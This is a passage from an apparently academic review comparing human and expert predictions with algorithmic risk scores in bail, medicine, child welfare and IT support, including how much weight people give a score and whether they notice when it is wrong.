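Dressel and Farid (2018) compared lay people with COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They recruited 400 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and used the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. On average, participants were right about 62% of the time and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Since 48% of the defendants were arrested again, someone who always answered "no" would have been right 52% of the time.

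Tan and colleagues give a higher figure for the participants, 67.0%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS. The participants' figure comes from the majority vote of the 20 people who judged each defendant. A second group, who were also told the defendant's race, reached 66.5%. Voting cancels out some individual mistakes, and a defendant usually appears before one judge, so 62% is the better figure to compare with a single expert.

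Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. They repeated it with 645 participants, who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. In the original, participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues gave this feedback to only some participants, chosen at random. They also asked about rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of the same defendants. The table shows the share of correct predictions, counting any probability above 50% as a "yes". For participants with feedback, it covers only the last ten of their 50 cases, after they had had time to learn from it.

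| | Any new arrest (48% of defendants) | New arrest for violence (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lay participants, with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Lay participants, no feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

Without feedback, participants were wrong about 40 of every 100 defendants when they predicted whether each would be arrested for violence. Only 11 in 100 had a new arrest for violence, so at least 29 of those 40 mistakes were false alarms. Participants wrongly flagged at least about a third of the defendants who were not arrested for violence, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were.

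Feedback can correct this quickly. A participant who repeatedly predicts violence and learns that she was wrong can improve just by answering "no" more often, even if she gets no better at judging which defendants are more likely to reoffend. Participants who received feedback did become less likely to predict reoffending, but they still did worse than they would have by always answering "no".

Judges rarely get feedback on their predictions, because they may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released. A judge with twenty years' experience may therefore have had less useful practice at prediction than a participant who spent an hour on 50 cases and was given the answers.

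Feedback probably helped the participants in Dressel and Farid's original study less than the nearly even base rate did. On the same question, Lin and colleagues' participants reached 62% accuracy without feedback and 64% with it, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the good performance in the original study a likely artefact of feedback. An even base rate helps because, if half of all defendants reoffend, someone who overestimates everybody's risk will still be right about many of them.

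### When the file gets longer

The short descriptions also helped the lay participants. Lin and colleagues also used two sets of cases with much more information, taken from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a common probation tool. Some participants saw only a person's age, gender and number of past arrests, while others read a paragraph covering ten risk factors, including employment and drug use.

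With the short descriptions, participants ranked people about as well as the statistical models did. The longer descriptions barely changed the participants' rankings but improved the rankings from the researchers' logistic regression. In one set of cases, 9% of the people on probation went back to prison. The half that participants with the longer descriptions ranked as riskier contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% for a random half. The riskier half contained 74% when the LSI-R ranked the cases and 80% when the regression did.

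Lay people can therefore match a formula when a few facts provide most of the information and somebody has already selected them. Selecting those facts may be a large part of an expert's skill, and the researchers had done it for the participants. Even the longer paragraphs contained only relevant facts, while a real file also includes much else, such as victim statements and lawyers' arguments.

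Lin and colleagues recruited no probation officers, so it is unclear whether officers would have used the extra facts better. Evidence about judges gives some reason to doubt that they would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Dhami and Ayton's (2001) experiment on bail decisions, in which a simple rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5% of participants.

### Do people and COMPAS make different mistakes?

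Lay people who are no more accurate than COMPAS could still be useful if they were right about different defendants. Tan and colleagues looked for this in Dressel and Farid's data. They averaged the 20 answers about each defendant to make a human score and compared it with COMPAS:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human score right | 49.0% of defendants | 15.9% |
| Human score wrong | 16.2% | 18.9% |

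Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have predicted correctly for 81% of the defendants, much better than COMPAS alone.

In practice, the researchers could not find a way to tell which score to believe. They fitted models that combined both scores, in some cases with facts about the defendants. The best combined model had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the human score and 0.71 for COMPAS. Picking one score at random for each defendant gave an AUC of up to 0.73. For the roughly one-third of defendants on whom the scores disagreed, the best combined model had an AUC of only 0.60, which varied by about 0.07 between test samples.

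Both the participants and COMPAS relied mainly on age and the number of earlier offences. The defendants whom only the participants judged correctly had similar ages and records to those whom only COMPAS judged correctly, so the models had little information for telling the two groups apart. The participants also saw only a description of each defendant, so the result does not rule out that a judge, who sees the defendant and the whole file, could add something to COMPAS.

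### Broken legs and noise

Meehl's best-known example of what a human could add is a broken leg. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this evening because he nearly always does, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Private information is most useful in cases like this, where it almost settles the outcome.

The Glasgow-Blatchford score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, to estimate how likely a patient with bleeding in the stomach or gut is to need treatment in hospital. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that the nine do not include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. This information may also be missing from the records of a patient who has had little contact with doctors, but the doctor on duty can ask the patient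 for it.

Most of what an expert notices about a case is less decisive than a broken leg, however, and some of it has no bearing on the outcome. In one study that Alur and colleagues cite, judges gave longer sentences to juveniles after the Louisiana State University football team unexpectedly lost.

Kleinberg and colleagues' (2018) study of real bail decisions suggests that such noise can outweigh the private information. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. The judges were too lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge and too strict with low-risk people who faced a serious one. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges. In simulations, following the model led to less crime than following the judges. The model reproduces how judges typically respond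 to the recorded facts but leaves out their reactions to everything else, so its better results suggest that those other reactions did more harm than good on average.

This simulation required assumptions about what detained defendants would have done if released. The result also depends on which formula is compared with the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the decisions of judges who had no score with the recommendations of the PSA, the nine-item pretrial checklist. In their data, the judges made fewer errors about reoffending than the PSA did.

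### Testing for information that the model lacks

An expert can have valuable information and still predict worse than a formula. Alur and colleagues show this with a small model. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a recorded fact X, an unrecorded fact U and some chance variation. The algorithm has access only to X and predicts X. The expert sees both X and U but notices only whether each is positive or negative, so she predicts sign(X) + sign(U), plus some noise of her own. If X is 4 and U is −1, then, ignoring chance variation and the expert's noise, the outcome is 3. The algorithm predicts 4 and is off by 1, while the expert predicts 1 − 1 = 0 and is off by 3. But she has noticed that U is negative, which no algorithm with access only to X could do.

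Comparing accuracy would miss this, so Alur and colleagues developed a different test. They take past cases with known model inputs, expert decisions and outcomes, and pair up those with identical inputs. Any model that uses only those inputs must give both cases in a pair the same score. Suppose two patients match on all nine facts in the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Doctors admit the first, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and send home the second, who recovers. Both decisions were right, and if the doctors had swapped them, both would have been wrong.

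If doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, they would pick the right patient to admit in each pair only by luck, and over many pairs they would be wrong as often as right. To test this, the researchers swap the two decisions in randomly chosen pairs, count the errors again and repeat this 1,000 times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the doctors must have used information beyond those nine facts.

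Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with acute bleeding. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home was correct if he neither died nor returned to hospital within that time. By this standard, simple cut-offs on the score were more accurate than the doctors:

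| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' accuracy is low partly by choice. Doctors who followed the last rule would get the most decisions right, but they would send home 27% of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome. A doctor who thinks that mistake is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital would not want to use the rule.

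The test nevertheless gave strong evidence that the doctors had extra information. Among 1,000 pairs of identical patients, swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors in only 44. The doctors had chosen the right patient to admit in 42 of these and the wrong one in 2, a split that would be extremely unlikely by chance. Because the doctors admitted most patients, they made different decisions for the two patients in few pairs, and the test gives little idea of how often their information would improve a decision.

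### Finding the cases where a human helps

A hospital would also want to know which patients to ask the doctor about. In their 2024 paper, Alur and colleagues first sorted 2,893 of the patients into groups with identical inputs. Most of the 669 groups had only a handful of people, too few to judge the doctors' performance in each.

They then used a looser definition of "identical". A hospital chooses a class of models that it could realistically use. A group S counts as indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

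|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome and α for a small number. In words, none of the models' predictions has more than a weak relationship with the outcome inside the group. The researchers then check whether the expert's judgement does. If it does, they use it to adjust the prediction for that group, and otherwise they give it no weight. With simple decision trees of up to three levels as the class of models, the bleeding patients fell into just seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still added information.

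*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applies the same approach to a diagnosis task, in which three radiologists and eight algorithms checked 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But for 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung, so they cleared none of the healthy patients in this group. The radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of them. The researchers conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these 148 patients.

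This result depends on the measure used, a correlation that is zero for anyone who gives the same answer every time. The radiologists had almost no advantage in number of correct diagnoses. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung. The algorithms diagnosed one in every patient, so they were right about 106, and the radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107.

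The radiologists' opinions could still improve the probabilities. The first radiologist cleared 35 of the 148 patients, and 17 of those 35 (49%) had a collapsed lung, compared with 79% of the patients she did not clear. Assigning each patient the rate for their group gives a Brier score of 0.187, a small improvement on the 0.203 from assigning everyone the overall rate of 72%. The comparison may favour the radiologists, because the diagnosis counted as correct was the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share their habits.

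### Expertise or just a better view?

Passing such a test does not require expertise. Alur, Raghavan and Shah also reanalysed an experiment in which people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had solved it. This was not risk scoring, and the participants had seen at most twelve examples with answers. The researchers' model, which used 33 features of each photograph, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of participants. Yet the participants' guesses added information to the model's predictions, even when the participants had seen no examples. They could look at the whole photograph, while the model had only the 33 features.

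The emergency doctors may likewise owe some of their success to seeing the patients in person. A receptionist who asked every patient about blood thinners might also pass the test. Researchers would have to let untrained people see the same patients to find out what medical training adds.

Few studies compare the predictions experts and lay people make before they see a risk score. Laboratory studies have mostly tested lay people, while studies of judges usually rely on court records. The two sets of results cannot be combined, because the lay participants read only a few selected facts and the court records lack outcomes for detained defendants.

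One useful experiment would give experts and lay people the same short descriptions, so that any difference in their predictions came from how they used the facts. The Catalan study did this, but with only eleven cases. A second experiment would give both groups the full file and let them watch the hearing, to test whether experts are better at telling a rare but decisive fact (a "broken leg") from noise. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants in existing laboratory studies have seen only consistent, relevant facts, so apparently no one has run this second experiment yet.

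## Who changes their estimate more after seeing a score, and does it help?

In most experiments, people who know more about a subject give less weight to advice than others do. National security professionals adjusted their estimates toward the same forecasts less than lay people did, and the people who knew most about baseball made the least use of a good rule for picking award winners. In the Catalan experiment, however, domain experts revised their predictions more often than anyone else. How much people should revise depends on how their errors compare with the score's, so revising less is a mistake only for those who aren't accurate enough to justify it.

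### How far should a person move?

Suppose a psychologist estimates a prisoner's risk, sees a score and settles on a mixture of the two. If w is the weight she gives the score, then

revised prediction = (1 − w) × initial prediction + w × score

Let h be the typical size of her errors and a the typical size of the score's errors, both measured as standard deviations from the true risk. Assume that neither is biased, so that on average each is neither too high nor too low. The correlation r describes how far the two share their mistakes. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together. The average squared error of the revised prediction is then

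(1 − w)²h² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)rha

Plotted against w, this makes a U-shaped curve, and the best weight is at the bottom, where the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)h² + 2wa² + 2(1 − 2w)rha = 0

Solving for w gives

w = (h² − rha) / (h² + a² − 2rha)

If the psychologist and the score are equally accurate (h = a), the best weight on the score is 0.5 for any correlation below 1. If her typical error is 30 percentage points, the score's is 20 and the correlation is 0.3, the best weight is (0.09 − 0.018) / (0.13 − 0.036), or about 0.77. For a colleague with a typical error of 15 points, it is (0.0225 − 0.009) / (0.0625 − 0.018), or about 0.30.

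The table shows the typical error after revision, in percentage points, for people of different accuracy. The score's error is 20 points and the correlation is 0.3 throughout.

| Person's own error | Weight 0 | Weight 0.30 | Weight 0.50 | Weight 0.77 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30.0 | 23.5 | 20.4 | 18.7 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 16.1 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 15.0 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

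The least accurate person does slightly worse by moving their estimate halfway to the score than by copying the score. The most accurate person should move less than halfway. Moving her estimate a little helps, but if she moves it as far as the least accurate person should, her errors will be larger than if she had ignored the score. An expert is rarely right to ignore the score completely, because combining two imperfect estimates with different errors usually produces a better one.

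That benefit shrinks when the person's errors and the score's errors are correlated. If the correlation is above two thirds, the person with 30-point errors should adopt the score, because her own estimate doesn't improve it. Errors are likely to be correlated when people and models rely on the same few facts, as the lay participants and COMPAS did with age and earlier offences. The assumption about bias also matters. Lin and colleagues' participants who received no feedback greatly overestimated violent reoffending, and people who consistently overestimate need to lower all their estimates as well as consult a score.

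Nobody can observe a prisoner's true risk, but researchers can still work out the best weight from recorded predictions and outcomes. The formula is equivalent to

w = 0.5 + (person's Brier score − tool's Brier score) / (2 × average squared gap between the two predictions)

In the first example, the Brier scores would differ by 0.05 and the average squared gap would be 0.094, which again gives 0.77. Researchers would need many cases to estimate this value reliably, but they could then judge whether a group changed its estimates too little, not only whether it changed them less than another group did.

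### Professionals who discounted good advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared 70 professionals who worked on national security for the US government with 301 lay people from Mechanical Turk. The tasks were not risk scoring. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events, then saw advice and could revise their answers. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the numbers were the same. The three forecasts came from participants in an online forecasting tournament:

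| Event | Advice | Outcome | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes (29 December) | 1.55 |
| The United Kingdom formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes (29 March) | 0.42 |

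These Brier scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so they run from 0 to 2, twice the range of the scores given for the Catalan study.

Across all four tasks, the professionals gave the advice less weight than the lay people did, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Lay people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, while the professionals discounted it heavily whatever its source. Logg and colleagues plot the average weights without printing the values, but they put the professionals below the 30% usual in studies of advice. In a separate experiment in the same paper, 202 lay participants estimated how heavy the same person was. They gave the same advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

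Professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when they believed the advice came from people. When they believed it came from an algorithm, the lay people were more accurate, which Logg and colleagues attribute to the professionals giving the advice less weight. For example, suppose a professional and a lay person both put the chance of Tesla's reaching its target at 60%, both receive advice of 20%, and Tesla misses the target. The professional gives the advice a weight of 0.1 and ends at 56%, with a Brier score of 0.63. The lay person gives it a weight of 0.5 and ends at 40%, with a better score of 0.32.

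This kind of advice usually deserves a lot of weight because averaging many people's forecasts cancels out some of their mistakes. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues, 671 participants made a visual estimate and received advice from either one randomly chosen person or an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. If a participant is no better at the task than those 314, her estimate should count as one of 315, so the best weight on the group's average is 314/315. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34. They gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, when the best weight between two equally good estimators is 0.5. Lay people therefore also change their estimates too little, although the national security professionals fell further short.

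The professionals would have been right to give the advice little weight if they were much more accurate than it was. If the correlation between their errors and the advice's errors is 0.3, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 is right for someone whose typical error is about three quarters of the advice's. Logg and colleagues do not report how accurate each group was before it saw the advice, so readers cannot calculate the professionals' best weight from the paper. The professionals and lay people were equally accurate when the advice came from people, which gives little reason to think the professionals were much more accurate than the advice.

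The accuracy result is less secure than the difference in weight, because it rests on three events. Copying the advice every time would have produced an average Brier score of 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 for answering 50% to everything. On the cyber question, moving toward the advice made the estimate worse for anyone who had started above 12%. The accuracy of the two groups could have looked quite different if the sanctions had come three days later or Tesla had delivered 3,771 more cars. The comparison between the two labels gives the accuracy result some support, since the lay people did better than the professionals only in the condition where they also relied more on the advice. But that interaction was modest (p = 0.042).

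It is also unclear why the professionals discounted advice. Sixty-seven of the 70 were men, compared with about half of the lay group, and they were seven years older on average. They made forecasts at work more often than the lay people did, but averaged only 3.7 on a frequency scale from 1 to 7. The reported test of how much weight people gave to advice pools all four tasks, including the photograph and the Tesla forecast, where national security work offers no obvious advantage. A general habit of trusting one's own judgment would fit the results as well as knowledge of the field does. Logg and colleagues mention a similar result from Jacobson and colleagues (2011), in which experienced attorneys were less likely than law students to give weight to advice when they estimated verdicts.

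### Knowledge and confidence

In Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, participants took a quiz on baseball rules and then, instead of estimating probabilities, picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They saw each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team's position in the standings. The researchers also told them that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would give the right answer about 75% of the time.

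*The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reports that participants who did badly on the quiz used this rule more and picked more winners than the high scorers, who were more confident. To beat the rule, the high scorers had to predict when a player from a lower-placed team would win, and knowing the rules of baseball evidently did not help them do that. A probation officer may similarly know a lot about sentencing law or drug treatment without knowing which people a risk score rates too low.

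The baseball experiment cannot show that confidence caused participants to neglect the rule, because the more knowledgeable group may have differed in other ways. Sieck and Arkes directly tested whether overconfidence leads people to neglect a tool. Their participants used five facts about each prospective juror to decide whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and they performed worse than it. Feedback did not reduce their overconfidence in the first two experiments. In the third, stronger feedback about their calibration did reduce it, and participants then relied more on the equation and made better judgments. This supports the link between overconfidence and neglect of a tool, but the participants were not experts, so it is not evidence that experts are especially overconfident.

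Some evidence shows the same link within a profession. Sieck and Arkes cite a study by Whitecotton (1996), in which financial analysts who felt more confident before forecasting companies' earnings relied less on a decision aid. They also list other reasons why professionals might not use a tool. An auditor may feel that she would neglect her duty by leaving bond ratings to an equation, and some tools take effort to use. In one emergency department, doctors used an accurate aid for diagnosing heart disease on only 2.8% of patients once its use became voluntary. This figure doesn't show how lay people would have behaved, and a doctor who never opens a tool may be avoiding the effort rather than rejecting the tool's result.

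### Length of experience

Comparing experts with lay people hides any differences among experts, such as those between a second-year employee and a veteran. *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) therefore looked at years of experience among 153 IT support staff at a large Indian technology company. Their work was resolving technical problems, so this was again not a study of risk scoring. For each problem, a new tool listed likely solutions from a database of about 7,000, and an employee could select one for the tool to carry out. The tool's top suggestion was correct about 90% of the time, though the staff did not know this figure.

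Most staff received the same four problems twice, once with the tool and once without it, in random order. Overall they resolved 70% of tickets with the tool and 68% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the tool's effect varied greatly with experience. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of tickets resolved when staff used the tool, after statistical adjustments. The last column excludes repeated tickets, so having seen a problem before could not affect the result.

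| Years of IT experience | Staff | All tickets | First appearance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 45 | −21 | −29 |
| More than 3, up to 6 | 44 | +16 | −1 |
| More than 6, up to 9 | 26 | +20 | +21 |
| More than 9 | 38 | −5 | +5 |

Staff with more than six and up to nine years of experience clearly benefited from the tool in both analyses. The newest staff did worse with it, and the changes for the most experienced staff were too small to distinguish from zero. Staff with three to six years showed a gain only in the first analysis, so it is uncertain exactly how much experience staff need before the tool helps them.

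Allen and Choudhury attribute the pattern to two effects of experience. Experience makes people better at judging whether a suggestion is right, though each extra year adds less, and it also makes them less willing to accept suggestions. Both the newest and the most experienced staff often gave up tickets for which the tool had offered the correct solution. The newest tended to give up the harder tickets, which took other staff about nine minutes longer to resolve. The most experienced gave up easy and hard tickets alike, which suggests that difficulty was not their reason.

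In interviews, junior staff said they did not know enough to assess the suggestions. Senior staff felt they had a better understanding than the tool of how the company's systems fitted together, and they worried about being responsible if a suggested fix brought down an important server. When staff did use the tool on a ticket, those with more experience succeeded more often, although this trend fell just short of statistical significance in the strictest model. Senior staff therefore seem to have been held back by reluctance to use the tool rather than by a lack of skill with it.

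The IT staff's choice differs from weight on advice because they had to either run a solution or decline it, whereas a psychologist can move her estimate 30% of the way toward a score. The most experienced staff were also not veterans by the standards of a court or hospital, since nobody in the experiment was older than 35.

Even so, the result helps explain why experts use advice badly in some fields and well in others. An IT worker soon learns whether a fix worked. Allen and Choudhury suggest that experience teaches people much less in fields such as geopolitical forecasting, where causes are harder to identify, so a growing reluctance to take advice soon outweighs any gain in ability. Predicting reoffending is probably more like geopolitical forecasting than IT support, because judges rarely get feedback on their predictions. Long service could then make a judge more confident without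 making her much more accurate, so she would give a score less weight even though she should still rely on it heavily.

### Advice on questions without a right answer

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), a study of investment advice, is consistent with the professionals' results but is much weaker evidence. Its 240 participants ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, discussed them with a chatbot and ranked them again. The researchers chose in advance which ranking the chatbot would argue for, regardless of the participant's first ranking. People who rated their own investment expertise lower appeared more susceptible to the chatbot's advice.

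This finding was exploratory. The researchers designed the experiment to test whether the chatbot influenced people more when it adapted its style or arguments to them, and examined expertise as an additional question. When researchers test several such relationships, some can appear by chance, so a new study needs to test this one. Participants also rated their own expertise, which may partly reflect confidence instead of knowledge. The researchers chose stocks that people could reasonably rank in any order, so moving toward the chatbot's ranking was neither an improvement nor a mistake.

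### Why did the Catalan experts revise more often?

The Catalan revision rates were 37% for domain experts, 26% for lay participants and 13% for data scientists. The domain experts may still have given the score less weight, as Logg and colleagues found experts do with advice, because these rates measure only how often people changed their estimates. Logg and colleagues measured how much people changed them.

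If the domain experts did rely on the score more, one plausible reason is that they were familiar with the tool. The professionals in Logg and colleagues' study knew little about the algorithm that produced the number they saw, and the staff in Allen and Choudhury's study had received only an hour of training on their new tool. Some of the Catalan domain experts, by contrast, already worked with RisCanvi. However, familiarity does not explain why data scientists revised their estimates only half as often as lay participants, who presumably knew no more about RisCanvi than the data scientists did.

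How far each group's first estimates were from the score could explain the order of the three groups, if domain experts started farthest away and data scientists closest. In the investment study, Rahman and colleagues found that people who started farther from the chatbot's ranking moved more toward it. Domain experts used to the official RisCanvi formula may have started far from the score because the study's model treated some items, such as a violent current offence, in the opposite way to that formula. This remains a guess without each group's starting distances, but the recorded predictions could be used to test it.

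Confidence explains only part of the difference in how often the groups revised their estimates. The domain experts were slightly less confident than the lay participants, so they apparently lacked the overconfidence that may have held back the baseball experts. But the data scientists were about as confident as the domain experts and revised their estimates about a third as often.

Institutional habit may also have contributed, because Catalan prison staff reassess inmates regularly and changing an estimate is an ordinary part of their work. In the experiment, they faced none of the consequences that worried the senior IT staff, because nobody's release depended on their answers. At work, accountability could make them more or less willing to follow a score, since a psychologist might fear blame for following a bad one or for departing from a good one. The study cannot separate the effects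 of habit and familiarity, because the professionals who routinely used risk assessments usually had both.

Chance could explain some of the differences more easily than others. The paper does not report how much revision rates varied within each group. If we assume a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average for the 29 domain experts would have a standard error of about 5 points. Their 11-point lead over the several hundred lay participants would then be a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong after so many comparisons. The 24-point gap between domain experts and data scientists would be about three and a half standard errors of the difference, too large to attribute easily to chance, though it comes from only eleven cases and from professionals who volunteered.

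Many of the Catalan experts were probably right to move their estimates toward the score. The Justice Department professionals on the absolute scale began well below the model's AUC and finished slightly above it. The formula for the best weight cannot use an AUC, but the size of the initial gap suggests that the score deserved more than half the weight. The data science professionals on the same scale began level with the model, so moving about halfway toward the score would have been reasonable for them.

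## Who notices when a score is wrong?

Domain experts can often limit the damage from a wrong score if they have other evidence about the case. Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania investigated many families whose risk scores were far too low, because they had heard the calls and could read the files. When clinicians had no good way to check racially biased recommendations, they followed them about as readily as lay people did. In medical diagnosis, specialists and experienced clinicians resist wrong advice better than their colleagues, but they still do much worse with it than with correct advice.

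### A fault in a child welfare tool

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on the county's records of welfare, criminal justice and health services. For each child, it estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home and the chance that someone will report the child again. It converts both to a scale from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest number for any child in the report. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

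Some time after the launch, it emerged that database queries had been returning zeros in place of the true values. A parent with several earlier contacts with the welfare system could therefore appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study what workers do with wrong scores, because giving them false scores on purpose would have been unethical. They recalculated the score for each report and compared it with the one the worker had seen. The two scores were usually equal or close. A few differences had other causes, such as staff later identifying a different person as the perpetrator.

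The researchers left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports that workers could choose whether to investigate. The researchers then compared reports with similar displayed scores but different recalculated scores. Workers who followed only the displayed score would investigate the same share of reports regardless of the recalculated score.

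| Reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | Investigated | Investigated families that then received services |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed score was too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Displayed score was correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that the workers chose well, since the social workers who visited these families also found more need for help. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

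Workers corrected less when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Some of these mistakes were probably trivial, because a family with a correct score of 17 is almost as worrying as one with 18. Below the highest band of scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear evidence that workers corrected scores that were too high.

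Judges in Maryland seem to have done the reverse, according to a study of arithmetic mistakes in recommended sentences (Bushway, Owens and Piehl 2012, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues). The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were too low. Hotline workers may fear missing an abused child more than making an unnecessary visit. They also had something definite to find, since the entry hidden by a false zero was still in the family's file.

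### Did the workers notice the fault?

The workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's data system, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool showed only a score, without the facts behind it.

With this much information, a worker could compensate for a wrong score without realising that it was wrong. Suppose that, from the call and the file, she would put one family at 17 on the tool's scale and another at 11, but the tool displays 12 for both. If she weights the tool's score and her own estimate equally, she ends at 14.5 for the first family and 11.5 for the second, so she is more likely to investigate the first. Her own information has brought her closer to the right answer, even though she trusted the tool equally in both cases.

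To show that workers recognised wrong scores, we would need evidence that they gave those scores less weight than correct ones. The steady rate of investigation among the highest-risk families is some evidence of this, because workers who gave every score the same weight should have investigated fewer of these families as the displayed score fell. But the fault may have lowered scores most for families with the longest records, and workers may have found those records more alarming.

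The workers apparently never discovered the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but add that this could also have discouraged them from opening the original records. They also question whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well. The study doesn't show how much the workers' expertise helped, because no untrained people heard the same calls and read the same files.

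More recent evidence from college admissions also suggests that experts with plenty of other information can be hard to mislead. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026) built two models of an applicant's chance of admission to a selective American university. The models were similarly accurate but put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the scale. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. However, neither score was known to be wrong, and officers who give scores little weight would be safe from bad ones even if they couldn't recognise them.

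### Can lay people tell how accurate a score is?

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 lay participants to estimate the chance that American defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Each participant judged 25 defendants, and 304 also saw a risk score with an AUC of 0.67. Each prediction earned a reward of 1 minus its squared error, so 1 was perfect. The average reward was 0.756 without the score, 0.786 with it and 0.807 for the score alone, so participants who saw the score would have done better on average by copying it.

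The more confident participants were in their predictions, the worse they did. Their ratings of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to how well it had performed on their 25 cases. That performance ranged from 0.69 to 0.91.

Most of this variation was probably luck. Suppose every defendant has a true risk of 30% and the score is always 30%. It would get 0.91 for each defendant who complies and 0.51 for each who doesn't, averaging 0.79. Over 25 cases, that average has a standard deviation of about 0.04. Among 304 participants, luck alone would spread the averages from roughly 0.68 to 0.90, almost exactly the range that Green and Chen observed. Some participants would see a sound score do badly, and a judge with the same 25 descriptions could not have told that it was sound. The experiment shows that people cannot judge a score's accuracy from a small set of cases, which is a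 different task from spotting a missing conviction.

Green and Chen ran a larger experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, in which 1,156 lay participants made predictions about defendants and 732 about loan applicants, with 40 cases each. They presented the score in five ways, for example with an explanation or after the participant had made an initial prediction. In just one of the ten combinations of task and presentation, participants relied more on the score when it was closer to the outcome. In three, they relied on it less. This measure also depends partly on luck, because it compares each prediction with a single outcome.

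One group learned the outcome after every case, but they were no better at judging the score, and their predictions became worse. After the first outcome, many moved their predictions toward 0% or 100%, apparently because each outcome was a yes or no. Predictions of 0% became 1.8 times as common for defendants and 2.8 times as common for loans. On the defendant task, the group did no better than people who had never seen a score.

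### Race and the response to a score

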